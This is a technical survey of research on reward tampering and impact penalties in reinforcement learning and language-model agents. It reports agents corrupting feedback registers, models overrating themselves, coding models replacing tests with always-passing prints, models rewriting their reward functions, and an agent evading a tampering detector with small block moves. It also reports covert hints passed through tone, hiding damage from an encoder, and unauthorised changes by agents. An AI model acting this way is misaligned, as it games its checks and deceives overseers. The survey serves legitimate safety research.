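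Suppose the agent has visited all n states that might be corrupt and settled on a favourite. The same observations are possible in a world where the favourite has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Only those two states need to be corrupt. In that world, the agent loses 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 with a hundred states. This can happen even if the agent reasons faultlessly, because each state is the only source of evidence about its own reward.

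Richer feedback can fix this by letting the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, and they prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if one of two conditions holds for each:

- the agent can receive a report on the state from a place known to be safe, such as the laboratory
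- it can receive reports on the state from more than 2q places.

If two places are corrupt and five different places each send a report, at least three reports are correct, so a majority vote gives the right answer. Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations and stories about human values could provide enough correct reports for this to work. They are less hopeful about learning from a supervisor's actions, because those mostly give information about states close to the current one.

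The vote works because the errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. If a supervisor is wrong about a state no matter where the agent asks from, every report contains the same error. For example, five people who see only the front of a vase will agree that it is intact even if the back is cracked.

Where richer feedback is unavailable, the agent can optimise less hard. A quantilising agent, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ. They assume that rewards are spread out enough for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states to qualify. If there are N states and at most q of them are corrupt and worth nothing, the expected true reward per step is at least

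```
δ · ( 1 − q / ((1 − δ) · N) )
```

This lower bound is largest at δ = 1 − √(q/N), where it equals (1 − √(q/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent gets at least about 0.94 per step at this δ, out of a possible 1.

They also tried this in a small gridworld, a simulated board where the agent moves from tile to tile. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and the good tiles were worth 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard learning algorithm observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was about 0.01. Quantilising agents earned a true average of between 0.67 and 0.77, with large differences between runs because each agent picks one tile and stays there. With a single good tile, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold. Even a perfect quantiliser would choose the corrupt tile half the time in that case.

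The same method helps in the earlier example of 1,000 plans, ten of which score +2 but are worth −5. Choosing at random among plans that score at least 0.7 gives an average value of about 0.66, while choosing the highest-scoring plan gives −5. But raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the average to 0.40, because the ten bad plans make up a larger share of the candidates. Setting the threshold well therefore requires a rough idea of how many bad plans there are and how bad they can be.

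Throughout this work, the agent has an accurate signal of which state it is in. The majority vote depends on this signal because the agent has to know where each report came from and which state it concerns. Everitt and colleagues list a hidden or corrupted state signal as an open question.

### Pictures of diamonds taped to the camera

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that the state is visible. The agent and the reward function, which is the program that computes the reward, both receive only an observation of the state, and the agent can interfere with that observation.

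One example is a gridworld containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The intended task is to push diamonds into the goal area. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of its position, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the most recent observation of the goal area. Each time the agent visits a particular tile, a fake diamond is added to its view. The fakes work like small pictures taped to a camera lens, so they stay in view wherever the agent goes. To get the highest reward, the agent covers all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

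In the formal model, the observation is o = O(s; θ), where s is the state and θ describes how the features that matter for the task show up in the observation. The agent tampers when it moves θ outside its intended range. Turning the camera is usually acceptable, even though it changes what is visible, but taping a picture to the lens is tampering. In both cases the camera shows whatever is in front of it. The difference exists only once someone has specified which features matter and how much variation is acceptable, so even the definition of tampering depends on human judgment about the state.

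The simplest solution Everitt and colleagues consider is to base the reward on the complete history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably completes the task, there is a history-based reward function that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In the gridworld, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. An agent that visits the special tile gets no reward, because the visit is in its history. They acknowledge that this is of little practical use, because someone who knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful reward function would have to reward success by routes that nobody has specified, which requires inferring the state from the history.

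The other solution, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, bases the reward on what the agent believes. An agent that plans ahead uses a model to predict what it will observe, and the model's belief state summarises the parts of the history that help it make those predictions. An agent that has taped four pictures of diamonds to its lens can predict that the pictures will move with it and that the real diamonds will still be where it left them. If the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent believes are in the goal area, the pictures don't increase it.

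This works only if the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If developers inspected the model and shut the agent down when they disliked its beliefs, the model would no longer be private, and the agent could gain by changing its beliefs. The belief state also has to contain the relevant fact. In the gridworld it will, because a fifth picture clears the lens and the agent sees the real diamonds again. If no future observation depended on the diamonds, learning to predict observations would not require the model to track them.

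The reward function has to read the agent's belief state correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe a model that stores 90% confidence in state 1 as the pair (0.9, 0.1), while another model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for one of these encodings would reward the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the other. They show that an agent can be designed to have no incentive to alter its predictive model if it plans as though its current model will choose all its future actions. The encoding then stays stable enough to be readable in principle, but the agent can still seek out belief states that the reward function misreads. To reward an agent for diamonds, for example, the reward function has to detect the agent's belief in diamonds from a list of numbers that training produced and nobody designed, instead of detecting diamonds from a camera image.

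### Feedback stored in blocks

Testing such ideas with neural networks requires an environment in which tampering is physically possible. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) provides one in a 3D simulator where an agent collects apples. The supervisor's feedback reaches the agent only through a register made of two blocks, as a number set by the horizontal distance between them. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

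The accompanying formal model, the corrupt-feedback decision process, allows for more kinds of feedback than reward. At each step the agent takes an action and also submits a query k, such as "would this action be good?". The supervisor answers with true feedback D, and the agent receives a possibly corrupted version of it:

```
true feedback        D      =  δ(s, k)
observed feedback    D_obs  =  c(s′, k, D)
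```

Here δ is the supervisor's rule for answering, s′ is the next state and c is the corruption function. In REALab, the physics of the blocks determines c, so nobody has to choose it by hand.

REALab still relies on the true state in two places. Components called meters, which only the supervisor can read, use the simulator's state to calculate quantities such as the number of apples collected. The simulator also uses its state to compute the true return, which is the final score. Kumar and colleagues explicitly drop the assumption of secure feedback (that the signal arrives intact) but keep the assumption of accurate feedback (that the supervisor sends the right signal). An agent can corrupt a meter's reading on its way to the supervisor, but the original measurement is always correct. The user of a personal assistant has no comparable meter to measure whether the assistant has been helpful.

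REALab also makes tampering easier to avoid than it is in many real tasks, because the agent can collect apples without touching a block. In some experiments, the researchers had to move the registers closer to the apples before agents discovered that they could tamper. Kumar and colleagues therefore say a method should pass this test before anyone relies on the method, but they warn that one that passes could still fail elsewhere.

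### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a method that changes which action the feedback is about. Their supervisor gives approval, a score for how good an action is once its long-term consequences are taken into account. Since approval already covers the future, the agent only has to maximise the approval of its next action. At each step, the method works as follows:

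1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws another action from the same policy and submits it as a query.
3. It receives the supervisor's approval of the query, possibly corrupted by the action it carried out.
4. It makes the queried action more or less likely, depending on the approval.

Suppose an agent can either collect apples, which has an approval of 1, or push a register, which has an approval of 0. Pushing the register adds 10 to the next feedback. An ordinary agent receives 1 for collecting apples and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. Now suppose a decoupled agent pushes half the time. Queries about apples receive 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and queries about pushing receive 0 + 5 = 5. The average for apples is higher by 1, which is the true difference in approval, however often the agent pushes. Uesato and colleagues prove this in general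 for corruption that adds the same amount to the feedback on every query. The extra amount cancels out of the average update because it is independent of the query.

They tested two versions, based on two common families of learning algorithm, policy gradients and Q-learning. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the number in a register ever differed by more than 10 from the number the supervisor had written.

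| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
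| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% probably reflects accidental collisions with the blocks. Much of the improvement came from using approval at all. An agent that considers only the next step won't cross the room to reach a register, though it will grab one it happens to pass. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

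The tampering detector shows how a state estimator can fail under optimisation. When Uesato and colleagues tested it on an ordinary agent that it had not seen in training, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval does not need a detector, because the supervisor never has to recognise tampering.

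The method does need a supervisor who knows which actions are good. Its guarantee assumes that choosing the most approved action at every step gives the highest true return in the long run. The supervisor must judge actions this accurately without seeing their results, because the agent only asks about them. In the experiments, the supervisor was a neural network that had learned its judgments from the simulator's true rewards. The results therefore show that an agent can learn from a well-informed supervisor through a channel the agent could corrupt, but not what happens when the supervisor is wrong.

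The assumption about corruption is also strong, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that pushing the register adds 10 only to feedback on queries about pushing. If the agent pushes with probability p, those queries receive 10p on average, while queries about apples still receive 1, so training favours pushing once p exceeds 0.1. An assistant that persuades its user that persuasion is helpful would have this kind of effect. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work if such actions are rare enough at the start, as it does in this example when p starts below 0.1, but they leave the proof to future work.

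### Tampering by language models

Most of this theory predates capable language models. It predicts that training will favour controlling the reward over doing the task whenever control yields more reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this by having two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, grade their own work. The model's grade was its reward in one condition, while in another the model still graded itself but an external score set the reward.

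When the eight-billion-parameter model's own grade was its reward on a summarisation task, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the quality of its summaries, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, quality was about 0.20. This matches the prediction, though tampering took no skill in this setup because the model only had to write a high number. The theory does not fully explain the overrating, because models whose grades had no effect on the reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 on average, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. The external scores also came from reference answers, which a developer would not have for a new task.

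An AI can also tamper with the software that computes its reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a coding model that was allowed to edit its test environment and learned in training to replace the tests with print statements that always pass. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), models trained on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game sometimes rewrote their own reward function, without having been trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviews that experiment, puts the rate below 1% and notes that neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

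The older theory concerns what a given reward signal encourages. Denison and colleagues' result adds that a model can carry a habit of tampering from one environment into another, so removing the incentive in the new environment may not be enough. The main reservation in the review is that the training tasks were artificial and may not resemble what happens in practice, though incidents during safety tests in 2026 have made that question much less hypothetical.

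*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also applies the idea behind decoupled approval to language models. It trains a model on one step at a time, using an overseer's judgment of how useful that step will be later. In one task, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high even though its code failed better tests that the researchers had held back. With the one-step method, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Training did not favour easy tests, because the reward for passing them did not count towards the step in which the model wrote them.

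This protection disappeared when the overseer's judgment depended on results. In another task, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. When they judged each summary by whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision from it, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the copy picked up the hints. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the overseer should approve a step based on whether it seems good beforehand. This prevents one way of tampering but relies entirely on the overseer's foresight, and they acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to make a bad step look good.

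*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests learned approval in a gridworld from the original MONA work, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and be rewarded for two. Ordinary training led to blocking the camera in 91.5% of runs. With exact approval, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with classifiers that predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has probably not had time to find a classifier's flaws either, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

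A model can also influence its training without corrupting any individual piece of feedback. In RLHF, people usually compare answers that the model wrote. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. A language model evaluator then compared the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. After RLHF, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

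Given pairs of answers with similar content, the evaluator preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its choices preferred the one with the word 77% of the time. Each comparison records only which answer won, so the data don't show whether it won for its quality or for containing the word. This is aliasing again, except that the answers the model writes determine which features the evaluator's choices fail to separate. A corruption function would not capture the problem, because every comparison correctly records what the evaluator preferred.

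A more accurate reward model would not have been enough either. Hahm and colleagues also picked the best of several answers using reward models trained elsewhere, which had no bias towards the word. The word still became more common as the number of answers grew, because the answers that contained it were better. The effect disappeared only when answers with and without the word were about equally good.

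## Penalties for changing the world

A reward for carrying a box across a room does not account for damage to vases, carpets or wiring, and nobody could list everything the robot should leave alone. An impact penalty is meant to make such a list unnecessary. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows with how much the AI has changed the world, whatever the change is.

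Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two design choices. One is the baseline state, which the penalty compares the world against, and the other is the deviation measure d, which puts a number on the difference:

```
penalised reward  =  R(s)  −  β · d(s, s_base)
```

The number β sets how much the penalty counts. A robot that has to cross the room can walk around the vase with little extra effort, so even a modest penalty is enough to stop it from breaking the vase. A robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs, and its reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. A ban on all irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also prevent the second robot from making omelettes.

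### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if the AI is the only thing that changes the world. Otherwise the AI is penalised for changes it did not cause, so it can gain by preventing them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with a starting-state penalty removed the dish from the belt. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes the general problem that an agent penalised for effects on the world has an incentive to stop the environment, including any other agents in it.

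The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the AI had done nothing since the start. If a customer eats sushi from a conveyor belt, the customer eats it in that world too, so the AI has no reason to interfere. Now suppose the belt is carrying a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the AI earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalized. The AI then picks up the vase, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

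The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the AI had done nothing instead of its latest action. It removes the incentive to offset earlier changes because the AI is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it. Catching delayed effects, such as a vase falling off a belt some time after the AI put it there, requires simulating what happens after the action and after doing nothing, keeping the AI inactive from then on, and comparing the two over time.

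Some offsetting is desirable, however. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, wind will blow in and knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it does not cancel the penalty.

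### Measuring the deviation

One could measure deviation by how hard it would be for the AI to get back to the baseline. But one broken vase already makes that impossible, so breaking a hundred more would cost nothing extra. Relative reachability instead counts how many states the AI can no longer reach. Let Reach(x; y) be the probability that the AI, if it tried, would ever get from state x to state y. Then

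```
d_RR(s, s_base)  =  (1/|S|) · sum over states x of  max( 0, Reach(s_base; x) − Reach(s; x) )
```

where |S| is the number of states. A discounted version also takes into account how many steps the AI would need.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a list of goals. The designer chooses K auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Let V_i(s) be the highest return the AI could get for goal i from state s, and let Q_i(s, a) be the highest return it could get if it first took action a. Measured between states, the deviation is

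```
d_AU(s, s_base)  =  (1/K) · sum over goals i of  | V_i(s_base) − V_i(s) |
```

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use a version that compares an action with doing nothing, written ∅:

```
R_AUP(s, a)  =  R(s, a)  −  (λ/K) · sum over goals i of  | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |
```

Here λ plays the role of β. Nobody can write down the goal people really have, but an AI that stays able to pursue many other goals may also stay able to pursue that one. AUP normally penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from acquiring power it does not need.

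With the stepwise baseline, both measures avoided interference and offsetting in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds. They also kept an agent from pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck forever. To calculate relative reachability, though, one needs the true state in four places:

| Where the state enters | What the calculation needs | Where it came from in the gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
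| The current state s | The condition of everything in the world | The simulator gave it to the agent |
| The set of states S | A list of all the ways the world could be | The gridworlds were small enough to compare every pair of states |
| The distance Reach(x; y) | How easily the AI can get from any state to any other | The agent learned it from its own moves, assuming that each action always has the same result |
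| The inaction function I(s) | The state that follows s if the AI does nothing | A perfect model of the environment |

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does not need the full set of states or the distances between them, but it does need the attainable return for every auxiliary goal. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that computing relative reachability exactly is intractable beyond gridworlds, and suggest using a sample of representative states.

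### The baseline is a state that never happened

Better sensors would help determine the current state but could not reveal the baseline. Suppose perfect sensors in a house show a vase in pieces on the floor. They cannot show whether the vase would still be standing if the robot had stayed in its cupboard, because the robot did not stay there. Someone has to predict that from a model of everything else in the house, including the children and the dog.

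If the model wrongly predicts that the vase would have broken anyway, the robot can break it without penalty. The owner can discover a missed breakage later by picking up the vase, but no later observation directly shows what would have happened without the robot. A simulator can rerun the same situation with the agent switched off, but this is impossible in a real house.

Inaction can also be a bad baseline even when the agent correctly predicts what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A penalty measured against that crash would not count spilling coffee on the seats as damage. Lindner and colleagues say that designing safe baselines for continuous control is an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties in that setting.

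The penalty can also fail because the agent predicts accurately. Many environments are chaotic, so even walking across a room eventually changes the weather. An agent that could predict such effects would expect almost every action to lead to a very different world from doing nothing. It would do nothing if β were large, and if β were small enough for it to act, the penalty might be too weak to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues point out that agents that predict better are more prone to this problem.

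A coarser description of the world would help because it leaves out the positions of air molecules. So the penalty needs an encoder that merges states that differ only in ways nobody cares about but separates states that differ in value. The designer cannot check the second requirement without knowing what people value.

### Two vases and a faulty encoder

Suppose a robot relies on a learned encoder for the state of a room with two vases, A and B. Each vase is either intact or broken, which gives four states, and a broken vase stays broken. While both are intact, the robot can reach all four states. If it breaks B, it can reach only the two in which B is broken. It has lost two of the four states, so undiscounted relative reachability is 0.5.

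If the robot then breaks A as well, only one state remains reachable, and the total deviation is 0.75. Breaking the second vase adds only 0.25 to the deviation. Suppose β = 1 and breaking a vase gains the robot 0.3, perhaps by saving time. The penalty then deters the robot from breaking the first vase but not the second, even though the robot sees everything perfectly and the owner may value both equally.

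Now suppose the encoder cannot tell whether B is intact. It maps the four states to two codes, one for A intact and one for A broken. Breaking B leaves the code unchanged, so the penalty is 0. Breaking A removes one of the two codes, and the penalty is still 0.5, so a test that only involved vase A would not reveal the problem.

If the encoder misses the breakage of B with probability m, the expected penalty is 0.5 · (1 − m) for a first breakage. Breaking B pays when

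```
0.3  >  β · 0.5 · (1 − m),     which for β = 1 means     m  >  0.4
```

An error in the baseline has the same effect. If the model assigns probability q to B breaking anyway, the expected penalty is 0.5 · (1 − q), which is too small to deter the robot once q exceeds 0.4.

A larger β allows for more misses. With β = 2, the penalty works until m exceeds 0.7. No value of β helps if the encoder always misses the breakage. The calculation also assumes that misses are random. If the encoder misses breakages only in dim light, its average miss rate may be low, but the robot can learn to take its shortcuts at dusk.

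False alarms limit how far the designer can raise β. Suppose each useful action is worth 0.1, and the encoder wrongly registers a broken vase after a fraction f of such actions. The average cost is then β · 0.5 · f per action. Doing nothing costs nothing in AUP's formula, because the two terms in the penalty are then identical. The robot therefore stops working once β · f exceeds 0.2. To deter breakage and still let the robot work, β has to satisfy

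```
0.6 / (1 − m)   ≤   β   ≤   0.2 / f
```

Such a β exists only if f is at most (1 − m)/3. For example, if an encoder misses 70% of breakages, it must raise false alarms on no more than 10% of useful actions.

Software agents already have a similar problem. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate that blocks a language model's actions when they conflict with a record of the task's state. When the record is wrong, the gate blocks correct actions.

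The robot can also raise the miss rate itself. Suppose the encoder misses 10% of breakages in plain view. With β = 1, breaking the vase openly is worth 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, so the robot leaves it alone. But suppose the robot can first throw a cloth over the table, so that the encoder misses 90% of breakages. The effort subtracts 0.05, and the cloth adds no penalty because the robot could take it off again. Breaking the vase is then worth 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.2. To deter the covered breakage, β would have to be at least 5, and the robot would then stop working if more than 4% of useful actions set off false alarms.

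The choice of baseline affects when the robot can lower its penalty by hiding damage. With the inaction baseline, the robot is penalized at every step for which the damage is visible, so sweeping the debris under the sofa lowers all the later penalties. With the stepwise baseline, it has already been penalized by then, so it gains only by hiding the damage before or while it happens. *Towards a New Impact Measure* quotes the requirement that a safe measure leave an advanced agent no clever way to cause effects that evade the measure. Covering a table can be such a strategy when an encoder supplies the state.

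### An experiment with a one-number encoder

Turner and colleagues' 2020 experiment was an early test of whether an impact penalty could work without a list of states. They used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The rewards ignored the green cells, which stood for things the agent should leave undisturbed. Training had four stages:

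1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and collected images of the game.
2. An encoder learned to compress each image into a single number.
3. That number served as the only auxiliary reward, and a network spent a million steps learning how much of it the agent could obtain after each action.
4. The agent trained on its task for another 3.9 million steps, with the AUP penalty subtracted from its reward and λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1.

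Some tasks used slightly different schedules. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The side-effect score depends on how far the green cells ended up from where the simulator would have left them without the agent.

| Task | Side effects, relative to the unpenalised agent | Task reward, relative to the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
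| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

One number cannot describe a grid full of green patterns, so the encoder must have merged many states that differed in side effects. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty worked because destroying patterns tends to reduce how well an agent can achieve many different goals, so a penalty based on almost any goal would reflect some of the damage. They also suggest that the penalty may have made the task easier to learn, which would explain why the agent sometimes earned more reward with it.

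A variant without a learned encoder only partly supports the first explanation. It computed the auxiliary reward by applying random weights to a shrunken image. It cut side effects by 48% on the task with random yellow cells, but only slightly or not at all on the others. The learned encoder therefore helped on most tasks, although nobody had trained it specifically to detect green cells.

In most settings, side effects increased as the encoder went from one dimension to 4, 16 or 64. Larger encoders can capture more detail, but this is of little use if the agent cannot learn how its actions affect the encoding. The auxiliary rewards became harder to learn as dimensions were added, so the estimates of what the agent could attain were probably worse.

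Side effects also tended to increase with the number of environments the agent trained on. With a one-dimensional encoder, the reward fell too, and Turner and colleagues speculate that a single number could not encode so many environments. A 16-dimensional encoder still looked promising when every episode took place in a new environment. For each number of environments, even the worst version of AUP had fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent. At a penalty strength of λ = 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

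These results are encouraging about accidental damage. They are weaker evidence about an agent that gains by evading the penalty, because the task reward did not depend on the green cells and the agent mostly disturbed them in passing. In the two-vase example, by contrast, the robot always has a reason to look for damage that the encoder misses. Turner and colleagues also note that nobody had yet tested AUP in partially observable settings.

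### Is impact about the state of the world?

Turner has argued that it was a mistake to look for a distance between world states. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, an online essay, lists events, such as losing one's keys or being locked in a room, that change very little physically but matter a great deal to the person. Rearranging distant stars would be an enormous physical change that matters to almost nobody. On this view, an event has a large impact on someone if it greatly changes their ability to get what they want. Impact requires some physical difference, but the size of that difference is a poor guide to the size of the impact.

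AUP uses auxiliary goals to avoid needing a list of world states or a distance between them. An agent that can predict its own observations can have goals about those observations. The exact goals might not matter much, because money, computing power and control over people help with nearly any goal. A penalty based on random goals could therefore limit an agent's power even if none of the goals resembled a human one.

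The disagreement is partly about how to describe AUP's penalty. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* presents it as a distance between the current state and a baseline state, measured by attainable reward. Both descriptions fit a Markov decision process. They differ when the agent sees only part of the world, because a goal defined on observations is unaffected by a crack that never comes into view. The agent could also satisfy such a goal by putting a picture in front of its camera.

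Another reader of the essay argued that an agent compares states in its own model, never complete descriptions of the universe, and that a useful model already gives weight to what matters, so the distance between those states would be a good measure of impact. But a model gives weight to what matters for the agent's task, and a delivery robot may not need to know that the owner's mother made one of the vases.

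Another objection is that what people want depends on variables in their own models of the world, and these may not correspond to anything real. Someone who believes in ghosts, for example, may want the ghosts to be happy. An AI that preserves people's estimates of how well they can achieve their goals can succeed by deceiving them. Turner agreed and gave the example of a driver who is about to realise that the car is heading for a cliff. Distracting the driver would preserve the driver's estimate. If the AI is instead supposed to preserve what people can really achieve, someone has to define what that means for goals about things that may not exist, such as the happiness of ghosts.

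A third reader pointed out that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to know how much it had affected people, and asked what the penalty would add once the AI had that understanding. One reply was that slightly wrong auxiliary goals may do much less harm than a slightly wrong goal that an AI maximises. Turner replied that the essay explains why people find events impactful, not how to design a penalty. The method penalises actions that would give the AI the power to obstruct people, without measuring how much each person has lost.

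This defence is reasonable, but it narrows what the penalty can be expected to prevent. A robot that breaks a vase gains hardly any power, so a penalty on gaining power may not protect the vase. The argument is more convincing for large gains in power, because they affect so many goals that an encoder would be unlikely to miss all of them. The agent still has to estimate correctly what it can attain in the situations where it could gain the most.

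### Side effects as uncertainty about the goal

AUP began as a plausible idea without an agreed account of what problem it solves. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) provides one. It describes a game in which a human knows the true reward function and an assistant knows only the probability of each possible one. At a random time, the human tells the assistant which one is true. The assistant can't learn anything more about it before then, so it has to do reasonably well on average while staying able to do whatever the human turns out to want.

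If the human has a fixed probability p of revealing the reward at each step, the assistant can act optimally before then by maximising

```
R_avg(s)  −  p/(1 − p) · ( average over i of V_i(s_base)  −  average over i of V_i(s) )
```

Here R_avg is the average of the possible reward functions, i ranges over those functions weighted by their probability, and s_base is the state that a fixed policy such as doing nothing would have reached by that time. The assistant also discounts the future by an extra factor of 1 − p. The formula has the same shape as an impact penalty, with β as the weight on lost options. This weight is larger when the assistant is likely to need those options soon. It is 1 if p is 0.5, but only about 0.11 if p is 0.1.

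Unlike the usual version of AUP, this formula gives the assistant credit for becoming more capable. Turner and colleagues warn that this may be a bad idea in some environments, because an agent that seeks power may prevent people from correcting it.

Formally, the game is a partially observable decision process, but the assistant can observe everything except the reward function. Both players see the true state at every step, so the assistant always knows whether vase B is intact, even though it may not know whether the owner cares about it. An assistant with the faulty encoder from the two-vase example would calculate the same V_i whether B was intact or broken, so it would not detect a lost option when B broke. The human also reveals the reward as a number for every state, which presupposes that the human and the assistant share a list of states.

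Turner and colleagues tested AUP against this standard in two gridworlds, correcting the agent after ten steps and scoring it on reward functions it had not seen. They chose gridworlds because an algorithm can calculate the exact attainable return in them. They noted that SafeLife is far too large for this calculation.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Side effects are still common in agents built on language models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examines 2,211 runs of 11 frontier models and counts changes that the user had not authorised, such as guessing which message the user meant and sending it. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies agents that changed shared files as favours to one another when the required reviewer was unavailable.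 On tasks where such a favour could do damage, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed a team outside the exchange, although a safe alternative always existed.

Several recent methods again use a penalty. *LCO* (2026) models an agent as maximising a proxy reward minus a penalty for potential side effects at each step. The penalty depends on the state, but the agent receives only observations.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the true state in AUP with the agent's beliefs, as one part of a design for agents that accept shutdown. Let b be the agent's belief before an action and b′ its belief afterwards, including what it learns from a person's reply. The penalty averages the change in expected value over K auxiliary functions u_i:

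```
belief penalty  =  (1/K) · sum over i of  | E_b[u_i(s)] − E_b′[u_i(s)] |
```

The agent can calculate this penalty without access to the true state, which is an advance on the earlier formulas. But the penalty now measures changes in the agent's beliefs. If the agent breaks a vase and its model does not register the break, the penalty is zero. Conversely, if the agent thinks vase B has a 50% chance of being intact and a person's reply raises this to 90%, the expected value of "B is intact" changes by 0.4 and the agent is penalized, although nothing has happened to the vase.

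Nayebi suggests that for language models one could measure the change as the distance between internal representations, which takes a single pass through the model. He considers this workable for chats of about 4,000 tokens but says agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data. This measure would also have the same problem as the two-vase encoder, because the distance can reflect only what the model represents.

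The most developed test is in Overman and Bayati (2026), *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace AUP's attainable returns with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be weaker language models. Let a₀ be a cautious default action, U(s, a) the agent's own rating of an action, and q_i(s, a) the score from overseer i. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

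```
U(s, a)  −  λ · sum over overseers i of  | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀) |
```

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 that measures the harm done. It then changes λ by η · (ℓ − α), where α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. The system becomes more cautious when the loss is above α and less cautious when it is below. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss converges to at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

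The researchers tested this on 300 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each bug, with high, medium and low effort. About half of the high-effort patches contained a vulnerability that they had told the model to insert. Ten overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it and four random files from the project. The low-effort patch was the default.

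| Selection rule | Selected patches with a vulnerability | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
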